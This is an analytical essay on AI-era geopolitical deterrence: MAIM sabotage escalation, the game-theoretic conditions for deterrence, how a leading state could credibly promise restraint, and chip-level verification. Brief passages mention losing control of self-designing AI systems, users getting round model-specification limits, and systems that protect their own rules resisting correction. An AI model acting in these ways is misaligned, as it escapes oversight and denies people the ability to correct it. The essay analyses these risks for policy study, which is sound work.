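MAIM is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. They argue that a country a few months ahead could use a recursion to reach superintelligence before anyone caught up. It could also lose control of the result, because people would barely supervise the systems that designed their successors. The country's rivals and allies would therefore both have reason to fear the project, whether it succeeded or failed.

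A rival state's response would follow an escalation ladder, in which each step gives the developer a chance to back down before the next. The rival's intelligence agencies would first spy on the project to learn what to target. Insiders might then tamper with training data, or hackers might degrade a training run without anyone noticing. If covert sabotage failed, the rival could launch open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling system, and then missile strikes on the data centre itself. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

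Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the world. In their account, rival states can already disrupt frontier AI projects, and will want to once a project seems to threaten their survival. The paper does not call on any government to attack now. It recommends measures to make the situation less dangerous:

- telling rivals which projects would provoke sabotage, and how the response would escalate;
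- developing cyberattacks that can disable a project, so that a government need not use missiles;
- building large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people;
- leaving AI projects exposed to sabotage instead of hardening them;
- agreeing on inspections that can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that merely serves consumers.

The paper therefore contains both a prediction and a recommendation, and a reader can accept one without the other. Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims: that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, that it would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first claim a probability of 70 per cent and each of the others 60 per cent if the ones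 before it hold, so the probability of all three is about 25 per cent. These are personal judgements, and modest changes to them greatly alter the result. It would be 51 per cent if each probability were 80 per cent, and 12.5 per cent if each were 50 per cent.

Delaney argues that whether governments should encourage MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the case that sabotage would be good because it would slow development and keep any single country or company from dominating the rest.

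### How likely does failure have to be?

Let G be what a developer gains if its rivals leave it alone, and K what it loses if they stop it, both compared with never starting the project. If p is the chance that a rival catches and stops the project, the attempt is worth

(1 − p)G − pK

on average. The developer holds back when this is negative, which means when

p > G/(G + K).

The table sets G at 100.

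| Loss if stopped (K) | What it might represent | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that holding back would have saved | Cannot deter |
| 10 | Money spent on the project | 91% |
| 100 | A serious economic setback as well | 50% |
| 400 | Further punishment outside the AI industry | 20% |
| 10,000 | Nuclear destruction | 1% |

Mutual assured destruction belongs in the last row. It threatens a whole society in retaliation for an attack, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. MAIM threatens one project before it succeeds, which they call deterrence by denial because it discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is uncertain, since even a 1 per cent chance of destruction is frightening. But a state that threatens only to ruin a project has to be almost certain of succeeding.

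Some objections based on the nuclear comparison are unfair to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM lacks or may lack them. Two of these are that the victim knows who attacked and can still hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a developer loses its project whoever sabotaged it. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption, although sabotaging an unfinished project is preventive. Their reply holds if the sabotage is meant to deny the developer its project. But a developer that doesn't know who sabotaged it also doesn't know whose demands it would have to meet to avoid another attack.

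RAND's Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a harder problem. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses essentially the same thing, its programme, whether it halts its own AI development or is sabotaged. K is then close to zero, and the developer might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods than a recursion if those were less likely to provoke an attack. These benefits are real, but they come from slowing and steering a race that deterrence has failed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect matters to go that far, because they doubt that any state would continue regardless of such a response.

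A larger prize also makes deterrence harder. If G were 1,000 instead of 100, even the punishment that inflicts a loss of 400 on the developer would need a 71 per cent chance of success to deter it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that fear of certain defeat makes deterrence harder still, using the idea of a "suicide region", which also appears in Tan's model.

A state that fears defeat is harder to deter, because holding back is not safe if its rival goes ahead. If a state that holds back loses 50 when its rival wins, it is deterred only if p exceeds 150/(100 + K). With K at 400, the threshold rises from 20 to 30 per cent. With K at 10, it is above 100 per cent, so even certain sabotage would not deter the state. The threat therefore has to be mutual, because a state will give up its own bid only if it also believes it could stop its rival's.

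To stop the project, the rival has to notice it in time, decide to act, and succeed. If each step is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the rival stops the project 51 per cent of the time. A 91 per cent chance of stopping it requires each step to be about 97 per cent likely, while a 20 per cent chance requires about 58 per cent. Critics of MAIM have found reasons to doubt all three steps.

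### Noticing the project in time

Arnold (2025) objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, computing power and data centres, which reveal little about the advances in code and data that Kreps also stresses. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Its release surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, which suggests that American intelligence had not warned them.

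Arnold gives examples of two mistakes a state can make when monitoring a rival. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was only a national cloud-computing service, or it might miss a new model design and find that China had reached superintelligence first. The second mistake could seem fatal, so a frightened government may prefer to risk the first. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side rushes to strike first.

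Spying to get the missing information creates another problem, because an agent who can find out how far a laboratory has got can often steal its methods too. The developer cannot easily tell monitoring from theft, so it may respond with more secrecy, or with false information that makes its progress look slower than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they attribute both to the race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that states would spy on and sabotage each other anyway, and that MAIM would at least add communication and inspection. This is a good answer to the claim that rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it does not show that threats of sabotage deter. A developer has no reason to fear an attack if its rivals do not know about its project. The threat also gives a developer a new reason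 to hide, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a rival arms secretly because it would be attacked for arming openly.

Inspection might solve this if developers allowed it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it could detect only through the inspections it is demanding. It would have to threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or targets outside AI, and other governments have good reason to resist such blackmail.

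Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival that rejected talks and inspections, and went on hardening its project while others escalated, would have confirmed its hostile intentions. The strength of that evidence would depend on how often a harmless developer would do the same. If 90 per cent of states seeking dominance would refuse inspection, but so would 60 per cent of states that only wanted to protect their secrets, a refusal would raise an initial 30 per cent probability that a state was seeking dominance to only 39 per cent. Persisting through several rounds of sabotage would be stronger evidence, because fewer harmless developers would accept such losses.

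### Where is the red line?

A deterrent threat needs a red line, the act that will bring a response. According to the MIRI essay, the line should be one that a developer must cross to reach the forbidden result, and that rivals can monitor and explain clearly. Abecassis doubts that an intelligence recursion meets these conditions. By the time thousands of AI systems are doing research by themselves, a decisive advantage may be very close, and some people expect the last stage to take only days or weeks.

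A developer could also approach the line by "salami slicing", or taking steps so small that none of them seems to justify an attack. AI already speeds up research, and its share of the work may grow gradually. Rivals cannot easily set the line at an earlier point, because training a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, and the developer cannot predict exactly how good it will be. Engineers can then improve a finished model with further training or new tools, so test results from spring may be a poor guide to what it can do by autumn.

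Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. If it turned out to be faster, inspections could help rivals enforce an earlier line. Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its jet or drone, but is still more cautious than it would be without the risk.

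These examples show that vague threats can work when the punishment is severe. If K is 10,000, a developer that sees only a 5 per cent chance of a response will still hold back. A developer that would lose only the 10 it had spent on the project will continue unless it thinks failure is at least 91 per cent likely, and a vague threat will rarely convince it of that. Ambiguity therefore works much better at the top of the escalation ladder than at the bottom, where Hendrycks and colleagues want states to stay.

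Small acts of sabotage could make the line clearer. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, the developer will learn from the first attacks that it has gone too far. To learn this, it has to recognise them as attacks and know what provoked them, which it can't do if all it sees is a training run performing badly for no clear reason.

### Would sabotage work, and would a state dare to try it?

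The MIRI essay predicts that developers would notice tampering and return to an earlier copy of the model. Abecassis also doubts that malicious software would reach most of a developer's chips before someone switched off the power, since even Stuxnet probably damaged only a small share of Iran's centrifuges. He has taken part in role-playing exercises on the race to superintelligence in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even missiles stop AI development in a game. He admits that these games are a small sample.

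If sabotage only delays success, the deterrence condition changes. Suppose an attack postpones the gain of 100 by two years and costs the developer 10, and the developer discounts the gain by 10% for each year of delay. The project is still worth 0.81 × 100 − 10 = 71, so the developer goes ahead even if the attack is certain.

But this assumes that dominance is still achievable two years later. Dominance depends on being ahead, and Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States when they wrote. A delay longer than the lead would end the leader's chance to dominate, even if it eventually finished the system. The former laggard might then move ahead and become the next target. The exercises that Abecassis describes went much like this, and neither side was deterred or won. A defender of MAIM pointed out in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article that stealing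 the leader's model would have a similar effect, because it would narrow the gap between the two countries.

A country without a strong AI programme gains much less from delaying the leader. Russia, for example, would have to keep sabotaging the leader with no prospect of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

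A state may also be afraid to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of nuclear warning to show that vague threats can deter. If such a warning has kept China from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep China from attacking American data centres.

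MAIM can still work despite the risk of a wider conflict, because the developer faces that risk too. Suppose that a bid for dominance is certain to provoke sabotage, and that the sabotage works 80 per cent of the time. With G at 100 and K at 10, the bid is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12, so sabotage alone does not deter it. Now suppose that the dispute could also grow into a conflict that costs each side a further 390. The developer holds back if the chance of such a conflict exceeds about 3 per cent. The rival, which would lose 100 if the bid succeeded, still gains from sabotage if the chance is below about 21 per cent, leaving aside the direct cost of the operation. If the chance is between about 3 and 21 per cent, the threat therefore deters the developer and is worth carrying out for the rival.

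Either side can try to move the risk outside that range. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden the data centres and hide its progress. If China believed that retaliation made a wider conflict 30 per cent likely, it would no longer gain by attacking in this example. But China might not believe the threat, because the United States would suffer in that conflict too. Wildeford and Delaney call the strategy risky.

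Governments might not act even where the calculation favours it. Training AI is now normal business and firing missiles at a data centre is far outside accepted behaviour. Officials would need great confidence in forecasts about superintelligence to reverse that view. In Washington, opponents could call negotiation under threat giving in to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as security officials grasp what is at stake, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They even argue that a state pursuing total dominance through superintelligence could be committing an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Nuclear strategy changed quickly, but only after the world had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city. A recursion might offer no such demonstration until it was too late to respond.

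### How long could such a standoff last?

MAIM might hold for a time and then fail, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim it would last indefinitely. They hope it can hold back destabilising projects "for some years", until states move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. States would first rely on spying and the ability to sabotage, which inspections would gradually replace. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some means of detecting and stopping violations.

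Sabotage could become less effective before inspections are ready, because developers may learn to train models across many small sites or with far fewer chips. If a failed bid loses 10 and a successful one gains 100, a bid becomes attractive when the chance of being stopped falls from 95 to 85 per cent. Arnold notes that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on future AI-assisted verification for the period when development needs less computing power, and that these tools might arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

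States could try to stay vulnerable on purpose. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states might agree to keep their computing power in a few large sites and leave it unhardened. Delaney lists related steps for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, including holding cybersecurity below the highest level so that rivals can see what laboratories are doing. This would be hard to defend domestically, because a laboratory that is open to Chinese intelligence may also be open to criminals. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy takes the opposite approach and would remove the vulnerability on which MAIM depends.

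A government that expects the standoff to end will want to be ready before its rival, so it might stockpile chips or prepare a secret project while complying in public. Delaney therefore treats verification as the deciding factor in whether MAIM could last for years or decades, since a state that cannot confirm its rival's compliance is under pressure to break out first.

### Using the threat to hold an agreement together

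The best-known proposal of 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, starts with the agreement that Hendrycks and Khoja hope to reach later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the research group. The scenario is subtitled *Plan A* because it describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo describes verification as essential to the deal in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026.

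Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a mechanism in the plan called "mutually assured compute destruction". The two countries would place or design their large data centres so that neither could break the treaty and seize a decisive lead in computing power. If the deal collapsed, the chips could be disabled or destroyed first. The idea of enforcing limits on AI by force is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also works at MIRI, called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Under the newer plan, states would instead make their own data centres vulnerable before a dispute began.

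This answers part of Arnold's objection. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes auditing that would place at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, and the same share of America's, in monitored sites. A secret project that used the remaining 1.5 per cent would have one sixty-seventh of the country's computing power. If computing power doubles every year, that is about as much as the whole country had six years earlier.

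Better algorithms could close that gap, and chip audits would not reveal them. Plan A would make research findings public so that neither side can hoard a breakthrough. One reader on LessWrong objected that publication would spread the discoveries that might let someone build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan also tries to slow the search for better algorithms. A third wrote that if findings were kept secret instead and both governments learned of a very efficient method, each could secretly run superintelligent systems. The deal would then hold only if both feared losing control of those systems enough to refrain.

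The plan also offers a clearer red line. Governments would limit how fast anyone could install new computing power and auction permits for it, so inspectors could check for a breach by counting chips. The MIRI essay had called for a similar shift, towards limits on chip production or concentrations of computing power, and had accepted that it would delay some of AI's benefits. An agreed limit makes salami slicing harder, although the two sides could still disagree about what the chips were doing.

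Preparing the data centres in advance should make sabotage more likely to succeed, and a government could more easily justify disabling chips under a treaty that both sides had signed. But destroying the chips would make small violations matter more. Suppose that each country has 1,000 units of computing power, and only one hides any of it, keeping 15 units secret. While the treaty holds, the hidden chips are 1.5 per cent of that country's total. If both sides then lose everything in the monitored sites, the cheating country has all the remaining computing power. It might provoke the treaty's collapse if it thought it could finish a system before its rival rebuilt.

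The plan also does not remove the objection that deterrence would be temporary. According to one reader's summary, it assumes that the slowdown treaty will eventually fall apart, and the delay is mainly meant to let research on controlling AI move ahead of research on making it more capable. A ten-year delay might be worth having on those terms. But the governments would first have to want the treaty, and Semafor reported in July that the plan had already drawn criticism from people who dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity.

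Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that fear of sabotage gets reluctant governments to negotiate. Mazarr wants an alternative to threats of preventive war, and would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. A threat of sabotage may persuade a state that it cannot win alone, but the state also has to believe it will be safe if it stops trying.

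## Can a leading state convince rivals that it will not use its advantage against them?

A state that abandons its own bid for superintelligence, or lets another state build it first, must accept whatever the winner decides to do. The winner can promise to leave it alone, but such a promise is subject to the commitment problem that Powell describes. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could make the promise believable. They define this strategy, "restraint", as deciding not to threaten the survival of adversaries even if AI made that easy. This covers only survival, so a restrained leader could still win smaller disputes over trade or distant territory.

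### Signals that cost something

An aggressive government can promise restraint as easily as a peaceful one, so a costly signal may be more convincing. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A state sinks costs when it pays up front, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example through a public commitment that voters would punish a leader for abandoning. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

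Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more mechanisms by distinguishing when a state incurs a cost from whether that cost depends on its later behaviour. A state incurs instalment costs in the future whatever it does. It incurs reducible costs now but can recover them by doing what it said it would. The table gives examples from threats of war and the results of Quek's experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that one country had threatened war over territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

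| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Average rating at a cost of 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base in an ally's territory | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Running the base | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, but recoverable if it keeps its word | Bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

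Only reducible costs made a threat more believable when the cost was low. However, a threat with no cost was the same in all four experiments, and its rating still ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have affected the answers. That rating was lowest in the reducible-costs experiment, and at a cost of 2, reducible costs were no more convincing than tied hands. The participants were also judging threats by unnamed countries, which is quite different from judging a superpower's promise not to dominate the world.

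### A leader that may be restrained or aggressive

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model to promises of restraint. In their version, the leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose that if the rival attacks, each side loses 2 and the leader's programme stops. If the leader exploits its advantage, the rival loses 10. An aggressive leader gains 8 from doing so and a restrained one gains nothing. A rival that thinks the two types are equally likely expects to lose 5 by waiting, so it attacks unless the leader convincingly signals restraint. It waits only if it puts the chance of exploitation at 20 per cent or less.

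A sunk cost can reassure a rival only if a restrained leader would pay it and an aggressive one would not. If paying would prevent the attack, a restrained leader would pay up to 2, the amount it would lose in the attack. An aggressive leader would pay up to 10, because it would avoid losing 2 and also gain 8. The aggressive leader would therefore pay any amount that the restrained one would, so payment doesn't show the rival which type of leader it faces. The table shows the results for different amounts, and for the same amounts paid only as a penalty if the leader exploits its advantage.

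| Size of the cost | Would a restrained leader sink it? | Would an aggressive leader sink it? | As a penalty, would it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No, it exploits and keeps 7 |
| 5 | No | Yes | No, it exploits and keeps 3 |
| 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | No | No | Yes |

A sunk cost does not help a rival judge whether the leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader would accept any such cost that a restrained one would. Instalment costs, which are spread over time, fail too, since an aggressive leader can treat them as part of the cost of domination.

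A leader can reassure its rival by tying its hands, which means making a promise that carries a penalty if broken. With a penalty of at least 8, even an aggressive leader no longer gains by exploiting its advantage, so both types of leader make the promise and keep it. The rival still does not know which type it faces, but it can safely wait.

Patell and Guest find an exception. An aggressive leader might fear that its rival would catch up if it left its advantage unused. Suppose it counted that danger as a loss of 3, and the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint was 11. Keeping the promise would then mean a loss of 3, and breaking it would mean a net loss of 3 after the penalty. The leader would rather refuse to promise and suffer an attack, which it counted as a loss of only 2. The rival could then tell which leaders were aggressive, but it would respond to a refusal by attacking.

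The penalty must match the whole gain because the model treats the gain as known. Suppose instead that the rival thinks an aggressive leader's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. It would then expect a penalty of 8 to restrain 40 per cent of aggressive leaders. If it had put the chance of an aggressive leader at 30 per cent, it would lower its estimate of the chance of exploitation to 18 per cent, and it would wait.

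### When power changes and when leaders change

Large penalties are hard to arrange because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A signal has to influence a future government that is far stronger than the present one. If the United States deposited assets worth 5 per cent of its annual output and AI then made its economy ten times larger, the deposit would be worth only half a per cent of output. Reputation may lose its value too, because a dominant state could ignore other governments' penalties, as Delaney points out. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

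Governments may also be unwilling to make binding commitments. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, disputes the common view that the United States made such commitments throughout the Cold War. He argues that leaders avoided them so that they could stay out of wars they did not want to fight. His evidence concerns promises to fight, whereas a promise not to dominate a rival could not draw a state into a war. But a president might still want to keep the option of striking a rival that later became dangerous.

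The other difficulty is type shift. The leader may be restrained when it makes the promise and aggressive by the time it can break it, because new people take office or because the same people change as domination comes within reach. Let p be the chance of such a change, c the cost of an attack to the rival and L its loss from domination. Waiting then costs the rival pL on average, so it waits only if

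p ≤ c/L,

which is 20 per cent in the example. If two presidential elections fell between the promise and the advantage, and an aggressive government stayed in power once elected, each election could carry a risk of only about one in ten.

This result fits poorly with Patell and Guest's own model of tied hands. They assume that a leader who turns aggressive will exploit the advantage. But a penalty large enough to restrain a leader who was aggressive from the start should also restrain one who becomes aggressive later. A penalty of 8 restrains both if each would gain 8 from exploiting the advantage. Type shift matters only if the new leader would gain more than the penalty, perhaps because he values domination at 12. The limit of 20 per cent then applies to the chance of a leader like that, which is smaller than the chance of any turn towards aggression.

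If the penalty is too small, however, an aggressive leader will send the same signal as a restrained one, and the rival will learn nothing from it. The 20 per cent limit is then too high, because Patell and Guest calculate it as though the signal had convinced the rival that the leader was restrained at the start. If the rival initially saw a 10 per cent chance that the leader was already aggressive, it can tolerate only an 11 per cent chance that a restrained leader will become aggressive.

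Real rivals would be easier to reassure because they would be unsure about more than the leader's intentions. If a rival thinks the leader has only a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, it waits as long as it believes the leader is no more than 40 per cent likely to exploit one. If the chance of an advantage is 25 per cent, the limit rises to 80 per cent. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the leader's promise has to last only until then.

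### Declarations, model specifications and laws

Diplomacy is the easiest measure to take but also the weakest, because an aggressive government can hold the same meetings. It has some value against the risk that a state's intentions will change under a later government, since each new administration would have to repeat the assurances or be seen not to. It can also show the leading state whether its rival is considering an attack.

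Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has already accepted the principle in the United Nations Charter, and a system trained to honour it might refuse to help plan a conquest. But training does not reliably make AI systems follow their specifications, and users have often found ways round the limits. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also undo much of this training cheaply, so a rival would need proof that nobody had altered the model since its last inspection.

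Institutional checks would make it harder for one person to break the promise. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the Pentagon could restrict access to models without the sovereignty limits. Patell and Guest also propose ending "waived" special access programmes for weapons derived from AI. These are secret projects that the defense secretary has to describe to only a few members of Congress and their staff.

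Stronger powers for Congress might delay a first strike. Patell and Guest use that term for an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, with or without nuclear weapons. Presidents have sometimes used limited force without asking Congress first. They then have to report within 48 hours and stop within 60 days, but in 2011 the government argued that its air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities" under this rule. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Congress did not pass it or two later bills with similar aims. Even if it had, the 2014 bill might not have covered an attack by AI-designed weapons, which could end within hours and involve no members of the armed forces. Covert action is even harder to control, because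 the president can confine notice to eight senior members of Congress and in some cases give none beforehand.

Each of these measures adds a little to the penalty for breaking the promise, and Patell and Guest think that several together might be enough. In the example where the rival is unsure of the leader's gain, measures with a combined penalty of 5 would restrain a quarter of aggressive leaders. That would reduce the danger of exploitation from 25 per cent to about 19 per cent, just below the rival's threshold. But new rules for AI-derived weapons might also alarm the rival by suggesting that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

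### Deposits, locks and weapons that cannot strike first

Patell and Guest also consider mechanisms that would bind a leader more tightly. They call these speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

A leading state could reassure rivals through escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the leader keeps its promise (a "reducible cost"). In principle, the deposit can be as large as the gain from domination. Setting a date for its return is difficult, because an aggressive leader could behave well until that day. Patell and Guest instead suggest depositing AI chips indefinitely. The United States would house many of its chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

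The deposit would still have to be worth more to the leader than domination. If the chips abroad were worth 5 and domination 8, an aggressive leader would sacrifice them. It might also try to retake them by force, although it would have to move against the host and the rival simultaneously, before the host could destroy anything. To keep the deposit from losing relative value as the economy grew, the leader could add to it or include things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. War in the host country could also destroy the chips, as Amazon's experience in the Gulf suggests.

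Another possibility is an "active shield", a weapon with a lock that lets it fire only after an enemy has attacked. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about nanotechnology, proposed the idea in the 1980s. A rival would need to inspect these weapons and know that nobody could remove the locks. It would also need to know that the locked weapons made up most of the leader's arsenal, since ordinary weapons could still strike first. The lock would have to detect correctly whether an attack had begun. The owner might feed it false evidence of an attack to strike first, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep the weapon locked. A simpler lock could disable a missile that entered a particular country's airspace, because it would only need to detect the missile's location. But a nuclear missile with that lock could not retaliate against the country either, so the leader would give up part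 of its deterrent.

A leading state could also arrange for its data centres or weapons to shut down automatically if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a rough precedent. Under it, a complaint by any participant would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But an automatic shutdown would give the rival a reason to fake evidence of a first strike. If the leading state could override the shutdown to guard against faked evidence, it could also do so after it had really struck first.

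The most ambitious measures, which Patell and Guest call "foreclosure guarantees", would make domination impossible, or nearly so, by limiting what the leader's AI systems could do or would agree to do. Removing dangerous abilities is difficult because they tend to develop along with useful ones. An AI system that only helped with medicine or materials might still produce discoveries that someone could turn into weapons, or help design a successor without the limits. Developers could try to make each system refuse to build an unrestricted successor, but a system that protects its own rules is harder to correct if the rules turn out to be wrong.

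### Putting the guarantee in the chip

Most of these ideas depend on the rival being able to check them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe AI chips that could help, each with an extra processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove certain facts about the chip's work without revealing everything else, or it could block work that broke an agreed rule. Blocking gives stronger protection because a state can stop providing proof whenever it likes, while a chip that enforces the rule would keep doing so even if it were smuggled to a secret site.

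Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise that such chips might support. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop one state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping the computing power used in training, sharing access to the best models or letting each side switch off the other's chips. A sovereignty guarantee, which is close to what Patell and Guest mean by restraint, would let the leader move ahead but forbid it to threaten other states' security.

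A leading state would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, since it could keep most of the benefits of its lead, but its rivals have good reason to want a balance of power. A guarantee could cover foreseeable technologies, such as advanced missile defence, but by the time an unforeseen one appeared, the rivals would be too weak to demand a new rule. They may therefore press for a balance of power early, while they can still bargain. A balance is also easier to verify. A chip can count the calculations in a training run, but inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system to confirm that it was not inventing a way round nuclear deterrence.

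Both sides would have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each build a processor to the same specification and put both in every device, with the device locking if their outputs differed. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor and the device's case. Inspectors could also choose one in every thousand finished devices at random and test it thoroughly. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would catch at least one 63 per cent of the time. The chance falls to about 10 per cent with 100 tampered devices, and to 0.1 per cent with only one. Random testing is therefore better at exposing a large secret training project than at preventing the theft of a model, for which one compromised device might be enough.

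Older chips without the extra processor would need separate controls. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that the technology might take several years to develop. A government that feared a rival's breakthrough within a year or two could therefore not rely on such chips. Using the chips to confine weapons to defence would be harder, because a chip cannot easily detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

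### Does reassurance concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, though critics might object to making any concessions to adversaries, least of all when the United States is winning. A preventive war against a country of similar strength would do the United States severe harm even if it won, and a promise that makes the war less likely may be worth more than the ability to destroy the adversary. They point out that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

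How persuasive Patell and Guest's reply is depends on what a government wants and how likely it thinks an attack is. Suppose the United States would lose 0.5 by taking the reassuring measures, through chips kept abroad and options given up, and that the measures would certainly prevent an attack. A restrained government, which does not want to dominate its rivals and would lose 2 in an attack, benefits from the measures if the chance of an attack is otherwise above 25 per cent. An aggressive government would also give up the gain of 8 it would make if it were not attacked, so it accepts the measures only if that chance is above 85 per cent. The reply should therefore convince a government that has no wish to dominate and takes the danger of war seriously, but one that wants to dominate, or does not believe its rivals would dare to attack, has little reason to agree.

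Patell and Guest acknowledge another risk, that adversaries could press the United States for other promises once it had a reliable way to bind itself. A demand that it respect their survival might be reasonable, but they could then ask it to promise not to defend Taiwan. Patell and Guest want researchers to focus on mechanisms suited to reasonable demands, and to study whether several states binding themselves together could offer stronger guarantees than one acting alone. The mutual restraint that Mazarr favours would give the leader something in return for its promise, but each state would then have to verify that the other was keeping its promise.

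## How could a limited attack or an accident grow into a war?

A state that doubts its rival's promise of restraint would probably start small, perhaps by placing a spy or corrupting a few files, and might expect the conflict to stay limited. The rival could respond with something slightly worse, and after several rounds both could be fighting a war that neither would have started deliberately. An AI system that broke into a foreign network by mistake could set off the same escalation.

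### Competing in risk

A government that threatened to start a nuclear war over a data centre would be threatening its own destruction, so few would believe it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a more believable threat, one that leaves something to chance. A government can take a step, such as a blockade or a missile strike, after which nobody fully controls what happens. Schelling later compared two nuclear-armed states to mountaineers roped together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but each can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip.

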